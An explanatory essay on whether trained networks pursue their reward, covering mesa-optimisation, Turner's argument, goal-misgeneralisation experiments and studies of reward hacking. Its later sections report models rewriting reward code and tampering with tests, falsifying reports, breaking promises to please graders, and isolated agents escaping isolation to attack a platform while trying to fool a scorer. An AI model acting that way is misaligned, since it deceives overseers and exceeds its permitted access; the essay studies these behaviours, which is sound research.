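When an engineer ends a training run, what remains is a file of weights. The network goes into use with those weights, and normally no program computes a loss from then on. Without a loss there are no slopes, so gradient descent takes no more steps. If a memory fault alters one of the weights, the network simply runs with the altered weight. (Some systems keep learning while people use them, and for those systems training has not ended.)

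### Two robots with zero loss

An invented robot with two weights illustrates the difference this makes. The robot stands in the middle of a room and can go east or west. It detects the direction of a lamp and the direction of one particular corner, and each direction counts as 1 for east and −1 for west. The robot's score for going east is

score = w₁ × (lamp direction) + w₂ × (corner direction)

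It goes east if the score is positive and west if the score is negative. In training, the corner is in the east and the lamp always stands in it, so the score is w₁ + w₂. The engineer wants this to be 1 and uses the loss

L = (w₁ + w₂ − 1)²

The slope is 2(w₁ + w₂ − 1) for both weights, so gradient descent always changes them by the same amount. If they start at (0.8, 0), the score is 0.2 too low, and descent raises each weight by 0.1, to (0.9, 0.1). If they start at (0, 0.8), descent takes them to (0.1, 0.9). Both runs end with zero loss, and the two robots behave identically in the training room.

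The engineer stops training and moves the lamp to the west side of the room. The robot with weights (0.9, 0.1) has a score of −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8, so it goes west to the lamp. The robot with weights (0.1, 0.9) has a score of −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8, so it goes east to the empty corner. The difference w₁ − w₂ determines whether a robot goes to the lamp or the corner. Gradient descent on this loss never changes that difference, so the starting weights alone decided which robot the engineer got.

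Suppose a fault then changes the lamp robot's weights from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.9, 0.5). With the lamp back in the corner, the score would be 1.4 and the loss 0.16. If the engineer resumes training, each weight falls by 0.2, which brings them to (0.7, 0.3) and the loss to zero. Otherwise, the weights stay at (0.9, 0.5). A different fault could turn the lamp robot into a corner robot by changing its weights to (0.3, 0.9). Resumed training would move them to (0.2, 0.8), which again gives zero loss, but the robot would still go to the corner instead of the lamp.

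The equifinality here is in the loss, and the training process corrects the weights. The lamp robot also makes its own corrections. If someone carries the lamp to the other side of the room, the robot turns round and follows it. It does this without further training, and the correction concerns the lamp, which does not appear in the loss. Citing the recovery of the loss as evidence that the robot wants to reach the lamp therefore mistakes the training process's behaviour for the robot's.

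More varied training would have removed the ambiguity. If the lamp had stood in the west in half of the cases, with a desired score of −1, only the weights (1, 0) would have had zero loss, and descent would have produced a lamp robot from any starting weights. But an engineer has to think of varying the lamp's position, and a real network responds to far more than two features of its surroundings.

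### Learned optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what training optimised a system to do from what the system itself optimises for, if anything. It defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possibilities, such as plans or outputs, for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. In ordinary training, gradient descent is the *base optimiser* and the loss or reward is the *base objective*. The trained network may also run a search of its own, for instance by predicting the results of several plans and choosing the best one. The paper calls such a network a *mesa-optimiser*, or learned optimiser, and calls the objective in its search the *mesa-objective*. The mesa-objective is whatever objective happened to produce good results during training,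 and nobody writes it down.

On this definition, behaviour alone never makes something an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it runs no search, and the optimiser is the person who designed it. The lamp robot isn't an optimiser either, because it only adds two products and checks the sign of the result. Hubinger and colleagues would still say it has a *behavioural objective*, the objective that an ideal observer would infer from its actions. They add that even a brick has the behavioural objective of behaving like a brick, so the concept applies to almost anything.

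Their own example resembles the lamp and the corner. An agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where all the doors are red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it may go to the doors or to the red objects. If it goes to the red objects, it is *pseudo-aligned*, because its objective agreed with the base objective only on the training data. This is worrying because the agent may still be very good at finding its way through the new maze, and it would use that skill to reach the wrong objects.

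Hubinger and colleagues write that after training, the network's output "no longer depends on the base objective". If an engineer rewrote the loss function the day after training ended, the network would compute exactly what it did before. But its output still depends historically on the base objective, which explains how the weights got their values and why the network does well in situations like those it trained on.

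The emphasis on search is harder to defend as a condition for having a goal. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search produces coherent objectives, but acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them. Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, objects that the definition covers only one of two things people mean by optimisation. A *selection* process can try any candidate and get feedback on it, and only the final choice matters. A *control* process acts in the world and gets one attempt, in which every action affects what it can do next. A heat-seeking missile is a controller because it can't try several routes and then choose the best.

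Training a network is mostly selection, because the early weights can perform badly as long as the final ones are good. The resulting policy is a controller, because it can't redo what it has done. A delivery robot, for example, makes each trip only once. Some controllers also contain a selection process. A chess program examines many moves before it plays one, and only that move counts.

Demski's cases suggest that a system can show goal-like behaviour without any internal search. A plant pursues complicated ends in complicated surroundings, with no apparent target stored anywhere. A missile may have a simple model of where its target is heading and a formula for steering towards it, but never compare one route with another. By Hubinger and colleagues' definition, neither has a goal. The definition seems too strict for the missile, which is just as dangerous to a dodging plane whether or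 not it compares routes. It is better suited to identifying one particular danger, a network that explicitly plans against its developers' wishes.

Demski concedes that the line between selection and control is also blurred. Gradient descent is an odd kind of selection, because it considers one setting of the weights at a time and moves only to nearby settings. And if a robot learns on the job, it makes real deliveries with each intermediate setting of its weights, so the same updates that count as selection in a laboratory become part of a control process. Demski is half inclined to treat selection and control as two ways of analysing a system instead of two kinds of system. Both analyses are useful for the lamp robot, but the selection was among pairs of weights, while the control is over where the robot goes.

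### The comparison with evolution

Evolution is the usual real-world example of this gap. Natural selection favours organisms that leave more copies of their genes. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, it is a base optimiser that produced human brains, which are learned optimisers. Most organisms only follow rules of thumb that selection has preserved, but people make plans to pursue their own goals. Few people care how common their genes are, and some decide not to have children.

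This single case is enough to refute the claim that selecting hard for some result always produces a system that aims at that result, but it can't show how often selection fails to do so. Hubinger and colleagues call it an evocative analogy and do not expect it to hold up under close scrutiny.

One weakness of the popular analogy, which compares evolution directly with gradient descent, is that evolution does not set the connections in a brain. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander (2026) describes two nested processes. Evolution shaped the genome, which is too small to contain a person's vocabulary or their mother's face. Instead, the genome builds a brain that learns, largely by predicting its next sensory input and adjusting itself when it is wrong. In AI, the company that designs the training corresponds to evolution, and the training itself corresponds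 to the brain's learning. Alexander admits that he uses the popular version mainly because it is easier to explain.

The proper human counterpart of a reward is whatever signal the brain learns from during a lifetime, not the number of one's descendants. That signal involves things like food, sex and friendship, which people care about a good deal, so the gap between what trains a person and what the person pursues looks much smaller. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks the human case is weak evidence in either direction, because brains do much else besides learn from reward. He doubts, for instance, that learning from an innate reward explains the fear of death or parents' hopes for their children.

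The comparison also fails because the two learners have different information. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so they could hardly have made plans about it, but a large language model has trained on a lot of text about losses and rewards before reinforcement learning begins.

### Does a policy pursue its reward?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that a system trained on rewards will not necessarily want them, even though the word "reward" makes it easy to assume that it will. Turner calls a system a *reward optimiser* if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. A robot that collects rubbish would be one if it preferred a rise in its reward counter to a clean floor. Turner predicted that reinforcement learning with deep networks would not generally produce systems whose main aim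 is reward. Turner also made the conceptual claim that a reward is a signal for changing a network, not a statement of how good an outcome is.

The conceptual claim is easiest to see in REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method. After each action, it changes the weights by

Δθ = ηR ∇log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and R is the reward that followed. Suppose a robot is equally likely to go east or west, and it goes east. With a common formula for turning scores into probabilities and a step size of 1 on the score, a reward of 1 raises the probability of going east next time from 50% to 62%. A reward of 2 raises it to 73%, a reward of −1 lowers it to 38%, and a reward of 0 leaves it unchanged. The reward sets the direction and size of a change to the policy. The policy does not need to receive the number as an input, or to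 contain anything that represents it.

Turner imagines a person who presses a button to reward the rubbish-collecting robot. Each press strengthens whatever in the network led the robot to put rubbish in the bin, which is probably a response to rubbish rather than a thought about the button. If the robot later learned what the button does and pressed it itself, training would make it more likely to press the button again and less likely to collect rubbish. A robot that aims to collect rubbish would therefore have a reason not to press it, much as someone who loves their work and family has a reason not to try heroin.

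Turner's answer to the objection that training selects for policies that earn a lot of reward is that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot gets a reward exactly when it reaches the goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. The same applies to the lamp and the corner.

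Some mathematical results guarantee that a learning method will find the policy with the most reward. *Value iteration*, for example, works backwards from each reward to the situations that lead to it. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 100 that is ten moves away adds about 35 to the value of the current situation, and if nothing nearby is worth as much, the resulting policy chooses the moves that lead to it. Turner points out that a person who learned with such a guarantee would cross the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug. The guarantee applies only if the method takes every option into account, and a real robot that tried everything at least once would soon destroy itself.

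Hubinger and van Merwijk both replied that their 2019 paper had already made the basic point. Van Merwijk added that whether reward is called an "objective" doesn't change what anyone expects a network to do. This seems right about the conceptual claim. Richard Ngo, another researcher in the discussion, suggested asking separately what the learning algorithm optimises and what the policy optimises, which removes most of the apparent conflict. The distinction matters outside AI too, since de Font Reaulx describes a "puzzle of reward" about how the signal that updates a mind could also be what the mind is trying to get.

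### The case for reward-seeking

Turner's prediction about what training will produce is more open to dispute. Christiano replied that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should come to favour reward-seeking.

The two-weight robot illustrates this if we replace the corner with a button that delivers the reward. Suppose that in 99% of training cases the lamp and the button are both in the east. In the other 1% the lamp is in the west, but going east to the button still earns the reward, so the desired score is always 1. The only weights with zero loss are now (0, 1), which ignore the lamp. If training starts from the lamp robot's weights of (0.9, 0.1) and uses all the cases at every step, with a step size of 0.25, the robot starts choosing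 the button in the mismatched cases after 59 steps.

This calculation assumes that the loss gives the right answer no matter what the robot does. In reinforcement learning, a robot has to go to the button before training can strengthen its tendency to go there. A lamp robot that always heads west in the mismatched cases never gets the reward in the east, so it stays a lamp robot. Quintin Pope, who helped Turner develop the argument, made this point in the discussion. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, added that a capable system might deliberately avoid trying the button.

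This defence is strongest when the mismatch between reward and task is a remote button. When people grade a system's answers, mismatches are everywhere, because the system can nearly always score a little higher by considering what the graders will like, and it can discover this without stumbling on a hidden button. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how often reward and task diverge in training, and on whether the system ever behaves in ways that would expose the divergence. Both will vary between training runs, which is a good reason to doubt any general answer.

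Other critics point to systems that plan, such as DeepMind's AlphaZero, which plays Go and chess by searching possible continuations and favouring moves that lead to wins. Go programs of this kind are known to give up territory when they are ahead if that makes the win safer, because their objective records only who won, not by how much. Turner has answered that AlphaZero relies on a learned estimate of who is winning, which may track something that was merely correlated with winning. But a longer search replaces more of those estimates with actual results, so the critics have the stronger argument about AlphaZero. Even so, the program receives no reward during a match and pursues a win as its own copy of the rules defines it.

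A policy may also learn to learn. Suppose a machine has two levers, one that pays out 80% of the time and one that pays out 20% of the time, and somebody occasionally swaps them. A simple network trained by REINFORCE may learn only to pull the left lever, and after a swap it will keep pulling it until more training changes its weights. A network that has a memory and receives past payouts as input can do better. If there is a 1% chance of a swap before a given run of tries, each failure of the left lever multiplies the odds of a swap by four. The odds are 64 to 99 after three failures and 256 to 99 after four, at which point switching is the better choice. Training can produce a network that behaves roughly this way with its weights fixed.

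Such a network pursues payouts at run time, although the rule that trained it contains no model of levers or payouts. So a learning algorithm that does not plan for reward can still produce a policy that does. "Reward" is ambiguous here, because it could mean the payout numbers in the network's input or the reward the training program calculates. If an experimenter fed the network a false record of payouts, it would follow that record, whatever reward the training program would have calculated.

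### Selection by developers

Researchers also select among training algorithms, keeping those that earn high rewards. This may favour algorithms that produce reward-seekers, even if a given algorithm would not produce them on its own. Turner thinks this pressure is probably too weak to have this effect.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats all these pressures together. Its example is a coding agent whose reward depends on how many tests its code passes and on the score from a *reward model*, a second network that grades answers. Several motivations would earn the maximum reward, where a "motivation" is a way to predict what the agent does and implies nothing about a mechanism inside it. The agent might pursue reward for its own sake. It might pursue some distant aim, and behave well in training because developers must deploy it before it can act on that aim.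 Or it might have a patchwork of narrower habits that together produce the best-rewarded behaviour. All of these fit the training equally well, but they can lead to radically different outcomes once the system is in use, as *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses.

The motivation the developers intended may fit worse than any of them. If some of the tests are faulty and reward wrong answers, an agent that aims only to write correct code will get less reward than one that aims to pass the tests. The model could still end up with the intended motivation, because training rarely maximises reward fully, and much of a model's character comes from the text it learned from earlier.

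Developers can also select against reward-seeking. In one kind of experiment, they credibly offer a system a high reward for doing something harmful. A pure reward-seeker accepts, which gives the developers a reason to retrain it. A system that seeks influence after training would refuse the reward to avoid detection. This selection may therefore remove the reward-seekers that are easiest to catch and leave others in place.

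In a 2023 note, Turner restricted the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which don't build a model of the environment to plan with. Turner has also withdrawn one argument for the prediction, that a system was unlikely to come to aim at reward because it would know nothing about reward early in training. Language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen reasoning that involves it. Turner now thinks direct reward-seeking is more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that standard reinforcement learning will not produce a system that tampers with its reward signal at the expense of its tasks. Early evidence on reward-seeking comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), whose *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* found that a model increasingly sided with what it believed its grader rewarded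 as training went on.

Turner still claims that reward is not by definition what a trained system seeks, and none of the replies undermines this. Someone can examine the lever-pulling network and AlphaZero and find that they pursue payouts or wins, but the examination would be pointless if the definition of reinforcement learning had already settled what they seek.

### "It only predicts the next token"

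The same question arises about language models in different words. The first stage of training a language model lowers its loss on predicting the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word, in existing text. People who doubt that these models think will often say that the models only predict the next token.

Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), replies that this describes only a *base model*, which has been through only the first stage of training. Piper asked GPT-2, a small base model from 2019, who was president in 1880. It continued the question as if it were a fragment of a history book, inventing a passage about a president who resigned. A modern chatbot answers the question because developers have trained it further to follow instructions and give answers people approve of. It will even write a deliberately unlikely sentence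 if a user asks for one.

One of Piper's readers makes the best case for the other side. After every stage of training, a running language model still computes a probability for each possible next token, and a program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the cycle. Further training shifts the probabilities, but they remain the model's only output. The model has most of its information by the end of the first stage, and the impression of a helpful character can vanish when a cleverly worded prompt gets round the later training. On this view, the difference Piper describes is in how the predictions feel to a user, not in the kind of machine that makes them.

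The cycle is the same in the later stages of training, but "prediction" describes them poorly. A base model's probabilities are estimates of how a piece of human writing continues, and they can be wrong because the writing has an actual continuation. After reinforcement learning, the probabilities work as a policy. They determine what the model will write in reply to a user, and there is no existing reply for them to be right or wrong about.

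The description is also too vague for us to predict what a model will do. We could just as truthfully say that the lamp robot and the corner robot both only compute a score for going east, but we couldn't learn from that that they will behave differently when someone moves the lamp.

Piper says it is more accurate to describe chatbots as machines for interpreting text and identifying the response that their creators will approve of most. This repeats the original mistake in a new form. The later training rewarded approval, but Turner and Christiano disagree about whether the trained model identifies what will win approval or does something else that usually wins it.

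Alexander argues that calling a model "just" a next-token predictor confuses levels of optimisation. Evolution favoured brains that helped people survive and reproduce, but someone doing a sum is thinking about arithmetic, not reproduction. Similarly, the training loss rewards a language model for correct predictions without specifying how to make them. Alexander cites research at Anthropic on how Claude predicts the next line break in a text. The researchers found that the network represents its position in the line as a point on a helix-like curve in six dimensions and compares it with the length of the line by what amounts to a rotation, rather than using a simple table of which tokens tend to precede a line break.

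This is a good argument against inferring a model's inner workings from its loss. It applies to the base model too, so it doesn't depend on Piper's claims about later training. A network that tracks its position in a line with rotating curves is doing something more intricate than looking up word frequencies, but that intricacy doesn't show that the network wants anything.

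## Experiments on whether trained systems pursue their training target

Agents in real experiments have behaved much like the imaginary lamp robot. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the experimenters moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

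This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in new circumstances but uses them for something other than what its designers rewarded. An agent that got stuck or moved at random would have lost the skills as well.

Counting how often the agent got the coin would not have revealed the problem, because the coin is often on the agent's path anyway. In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

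An agent that runs to the end of a level might have learned to go right, or to go to the wall where the coin used to be. Langosco and colleagues tested which by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time, so "go right" is the better description of what it learned.

The training method uses an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which guides the actor's training by estimating how much reward will follow from each situation. The actor and the critic had learned different things. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor ran past that point. A visible coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimate. Anyone who had inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

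When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent went for the coin much more often, and more such levels helped further. Varying the target's position was less effective in a second game, where a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right-hand corner during training, the mouse learned to go to that corner. It still relied on the location when the experimenters varied the cheese's position within a small region there, and stopped only when the region was quite large.

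In a third game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good policy. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all. Sometimes it even tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys it had.

To check whether these are really goals, Langosco and colleagues took some example paths in a small grid and calculated the probability that each came from an agent rather than "just a device". The probability was 0.9999 for a path that led reliably to the goal's old location and 0.07 for one that got stuck. They did not apply the calculation to CoinRun, and it quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds. "Go right, and jump when something is in the way" could be a fairly simple rule, and following it is not obviously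 more like a person looking for a coin than like a rolling marble. These experiments are much better evidence that the agents did not pursue the coin than that they pursued something else.

### An agent that ignored its own reward

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found a more striking case in an agent that other researchers had built for a different purpose. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in a simulated landscape, in an order that changes each session. It gains reward for each correct sphere and loses some for each wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the order often went ahead, and the agent learned to follow it. When the experimenters supplied a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too and did far worse than an agent moving at random.

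The agent's input included its most recent reward, so it had all the information it needed to detect the mistake, but it kept following as the penalties accumulated. Reward had shaped this agent, yet the agent did not act to get more reward, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers by definition.

The same thing can happen without any change to the weights. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, with ten worked arithmetic examples, each containing two unknown quantities. In each example, the computer asked the user for the missing values before answering. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?" The examples fitted both "ask for whatever is missing" and "always ask something first".

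Misgeneralisation can also be partial. In another of their games, an agent gains reward for collecting apples, loses reward when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields for protection. One agent trained in sessions of 25 steps, with monsters nearly always present. In sessions of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. It still collected some apples, but fewer than it could have. An agent that trained in sessions of 100 steps, some of them free of monsters, did not have this problem.

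Shah and colleagues count a system's behaviour as consistent with a goal if the system performs the corresponding task well, whether or not it represents or desires the goal. They note that they designed many of their examples to go wrong, so the examples show that goal misgeneralisation can happen but give little evidence of how often it does.

### A hundred copies of one language model

Engineers often treat a good score on fresh examples as evidence that a network has learned what they wanted. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) tested this assumption on a hundred copies of BERT, a language model from Google. They trained each copy further to read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and in the starting weights of a small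 final layer.

On new examples of the same kind, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentence pairs that require some grammar. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a network that only checks whether the same words appear answers that it does. On pairs like this, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

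A copy that scored 0% applied the wrong rule every time rather than failing at random. That rule had worked well in training because sentences there that were made of the same words usually agreed in meaning.

Later work connected the two rules with the shape of the loss. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts that grouping the copies by their use of grammar gives almost the same groups as grouping them by the loss basin they ended up in. The copies resemble balls that have rolled into two hollows of nearly equal depth, and the training score measures the depth without identifying the hollow.

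A program that classifies sentences has no obvious goal, so these results don't bear directly on what an AI wants. But if a hundred nearly identical training runs can produce different rules with the same score, nobody can work out the rule from the score.

### Predicting what an agent will pursue

The early studies found individual cases of goal misgeneralisation. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) looked for regularities across 108 agents. Each agent learned to find an object of a certain shape and colour, such as a red cross, in a small maze. Most then trained again with a different object. The experimenters put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. Some of the shapes and one of the colours had never appeared in training.

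Nothing in training required the agents to have consistent preferences between such objects, but they mostly did. Brown and Young gave each object a score s for each agent and assumed that the agent chooses A over B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

If A scores 1 more than B, and B scores 1 more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. Scores calculated from three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. We can therefore say what such an agent tends to choose outside its training, but this doesn't prove that it has a goal, since an iron ball placed between pairs of magnets would also consistently move toward the stronger one.

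Agents also continued to value features of their first object after a second round of training that did not reward those features. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature.

A simplified version of Brown and Young's model shows why. Suppose an agent values an object at the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and training raises both by equal amounts until the sum is 1. Training on a red cross gives red 0.5 and cross 0.5. Training next on a red diamond starts from a sum of 0.5, because red already has that value, so it raises red to 0.75 and diamond to only 0.25. The agent now prefers a blue cross to a blue diamond, although its most recent training was on a diamond. Reversing the order of training would reverse the preference. The same arithmetic left the two-weight robots with whatever preference they started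 with.

Their full model predicts an agent's choices from its training history well, including for kinds of training that they had not used to fit it. It is less clear that the particular preferences carry over to other systems. Their agents usually favoured shape over colour, but Langosco and colleagues found the opposite in an agent trained to find a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem, the colour match, 89% of the time.

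If agents misgeneralise because unusual cases count for too little in training, one remedy is to make those cases count for more. Suppose a coin stands at the end of 99% of levels. An agent that always runs to the end gets at least 99% of the available reward, so training that maximises average reward does little to correct it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training agents to minimise their worst-case *regret* instead. An agent's regret in a level is the best possible reward minus the reward it gets. In the other 1% of levels, the regret of an agent that always runs to the end can be the coin's full value. The paper proves that an agent with close to the best average reward can still misgeneralise, while one with close to the smallest possible worst-case regret can't. In experiments on small grids, methods based on regret did better than standard training,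 though they did not always find the ideal policy. They also need some levels in which the coin is not at the end.

### Cheating for a high score

The more common complaint about large language models is that they pursue a high score too closely. *Reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, is common in current models. For example, a model might write a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

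*Reward tampering*, in which a system alters the mechanism that calculates its reward, has been much rarer. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious kinds of gaming, from flattering a user to falsifying a checklist. They then gave it access to the code for its reward. The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (about one in 730), and in 7 of those it also altered the tests that would have exposed the change. A model without the earlier training never tampered in 100,000 trials. Training on milder gaming can therefore lead to tampering, though the effect here was very weak.

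In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported stronger effects in a model that had learned to cheat in real coding environments. The model also became more willing to sabotage work and help malicious users. This wider misbehaviour largely disappeared when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, though it still learned to cheat. Training rewarded the same behaviour in both cases, but the models generalised from it differently.

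In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's training environments that they knew allowed cheating. In simulated security tests, the trained model attacked off-limits systems to get the answers. The starting model never did this. The trained model was also willing to tamper with its reward function. But it seemed well behaved in tests with no obvious grader and no reward for misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it sought to preserve itself, sabotage research or collect reward beyond the task at hand, and they describe it as seeking reward within a single task.

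A somewhat similar real incident happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing many agents on computer security problems. Some of the problems had no solution because of a mistake in the test. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked, more than to steal answers.

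Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their problems. Instead of simply submitting the answers, they spent days trying to fool a check they believed the scorer would run on how they had got them. OpenAI had not included any such check, so the answers would have passed. What the agents were pursuing depended on their beliefs about the scorer, not on the score it would actually have given them.

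Some of their behaviour is hard to explain if each agent wanted a high score for itself. Agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own problems but would give the others information, though some of these agents already thought they had no chance of passing. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that agents most often said they joined the attack to learn about the scorer, and that they only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. These conclusions come mainly from the agents' written reasoning, which the investigators had to analyse largely with other AI models. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

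### Several motives for the same cheat

Suppose a coding agent finds that a faulty test accepts a fixed answer, and submits that answer instead of a working program. It may have a habit of taking whatever route passes the tests, without representing who grades it or why. It may want to look successful to its grader. Or it may want the reward signal itself, the number that the training program calculates. Any of these would explain the cheating, but they lead to different behaviour in other situations.

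| Situation | Habit of passing tests | Wants to look successful | Wants the reward signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty test accepts a fixed answer | cheats | cheats | cheats |
| The agent comes to believe that its grader prefers a certain style of code | no change | adopts the style | adopts the style |
| The agent can raise its reward unseen, without doing the task | does the task | does the task | raises the reward |

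Most evaluations are like the first row, which is why Turner does not think widespread reward hacking refutes the prediction about reward optimisers. Nearly all the observed cases are unintended solutions to a task, not attempts to get the reward signal for its own sake.

An agent's written reasoning is also ambiguous. If it writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it may only be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating how AI systems talk in its training text. Or it may want the reward, either as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining, or for its own sake. Turner concludes that reading the reasoning can't show which explanation is right and that we need more careful tests.

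### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, a team from Apollo Research and OpenAI, ran an experiment like the one in the second row to test whether a model would follow its grader when the grader's preferences differ from those of the people the model serves. They changed the model's beliefs about the grader's preferences by training it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides. Stating the preferences in the prompt would not have worked well, because models often recognise this as a test and give the answer that seems likely to make them look good.

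One copy of the model read that graders reward double quotation marks in code while users prefer single ones. A second copy read the opposite. If the first copy uses double quotation marks in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the model has shifted 40 percentage points towards the grader. The grader's and users' preferences must conflict, because otherwise a model that cared only about users might infer that users like whatever the grader likes.

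The team checked the method on three versions of an open model, one trained to please a grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the correct target in nearly all the tests. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of coding tasks. The team suggests that its training was too weak to overcome the original model's bias towards the grader. If so, a change in a model's score over time is more informative than the score itself.

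They then applied the method to four successive stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model, which left out the safety training that a released model would get. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Its choices between the other parties changed less, so it had not just become more responsive to the documents in general. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

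Another experiment tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed the tool to finish its task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards finished tasks and the leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time after reading that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants finished tasks. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The results were similar in a second honesty test, in which the model could falsify a report.

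This is the strongest evidence so far that reinforcement learning can move a model towards pursuing its grader's approval. The model's beliefs about the grader caused the difference in behaviour, and a habit of passing tests can't easily explain that. The team also studied models that had become reward hackers through other training. In one open model, the average shift towards the grader on one style of code rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. In another, it rose only from 2 to 15, so the effect of learning to cheat varies between models.

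Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't distinguish wanting approval for its own sake from wanting it as a means to something else. A model trying to avoid retraining, for example, would also do what it thought its grader rewarded. A model that wants approval also may not want the reward signal itself, just as a person can write what an examiner likes without wanting to break into the office and change the mark.

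### Turner's test

Turner has proposed a test for reward optimisers that comes closer to the third row of the table. To pass, a system must choose the reward over the task more than 70% of the time when the two conflict, across a wide range of tasks. It must also try to influence the reward signal, for instance by altering the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. This behaviour must have emerged from ordinary reinforcement learning, not from instructions to maximise reward or from examples of systems doing so.

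Turner predicts that no system will meet these conditions. If a language model did, it might be imitating the many stories in its training data in which clever AI systems crave reward. Turner would therefore want to see the result repeated in a model trained without any text about AI, or other good evidence that reinforcement learning alone was responsible.

Nobody appears to have run the full test. Denison and colleagues' model could tamper but very rarely did. Qi and colleagues' model comes closer, because it was willing to tamper after reinforcement learning in real training environments, although they chose those environments because they were easy to cheat in. The attacks they describe were attempts to get a high score on a task, and a system may attempt that even if it wouldn't choose reward over finishing the task when it can't have both. Højmark and colleagues' results don't meet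 Turner's conditions either, since using the quotation marks a grader favours does not interfere with the reward signal.

The test would be hard to run well. A model that recognised the choice as a test might finish the task because it expected its testers to approve, and the experimenters would then wrongly conclude that it was not seeking reward. Using documents to change the model's beliefs might reduce this problem. Even a clear preference for reward would not show whether the model wanted reward for its own sake.

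Reinforcement learning produced both the agent that kept following its partner despite repeated penalties and the o3 version that broke its promises when it thought its grader would approve. Neither the definition of the method nor the reward lets us predict which behavior will result, so experimenters have to test each system. They may have to test it more than once, because the effect of beliefs about the grader on promise-breaking grew from 16 percentage points to 78 within the single o3 run.

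## Descent and settling while a trained model runs

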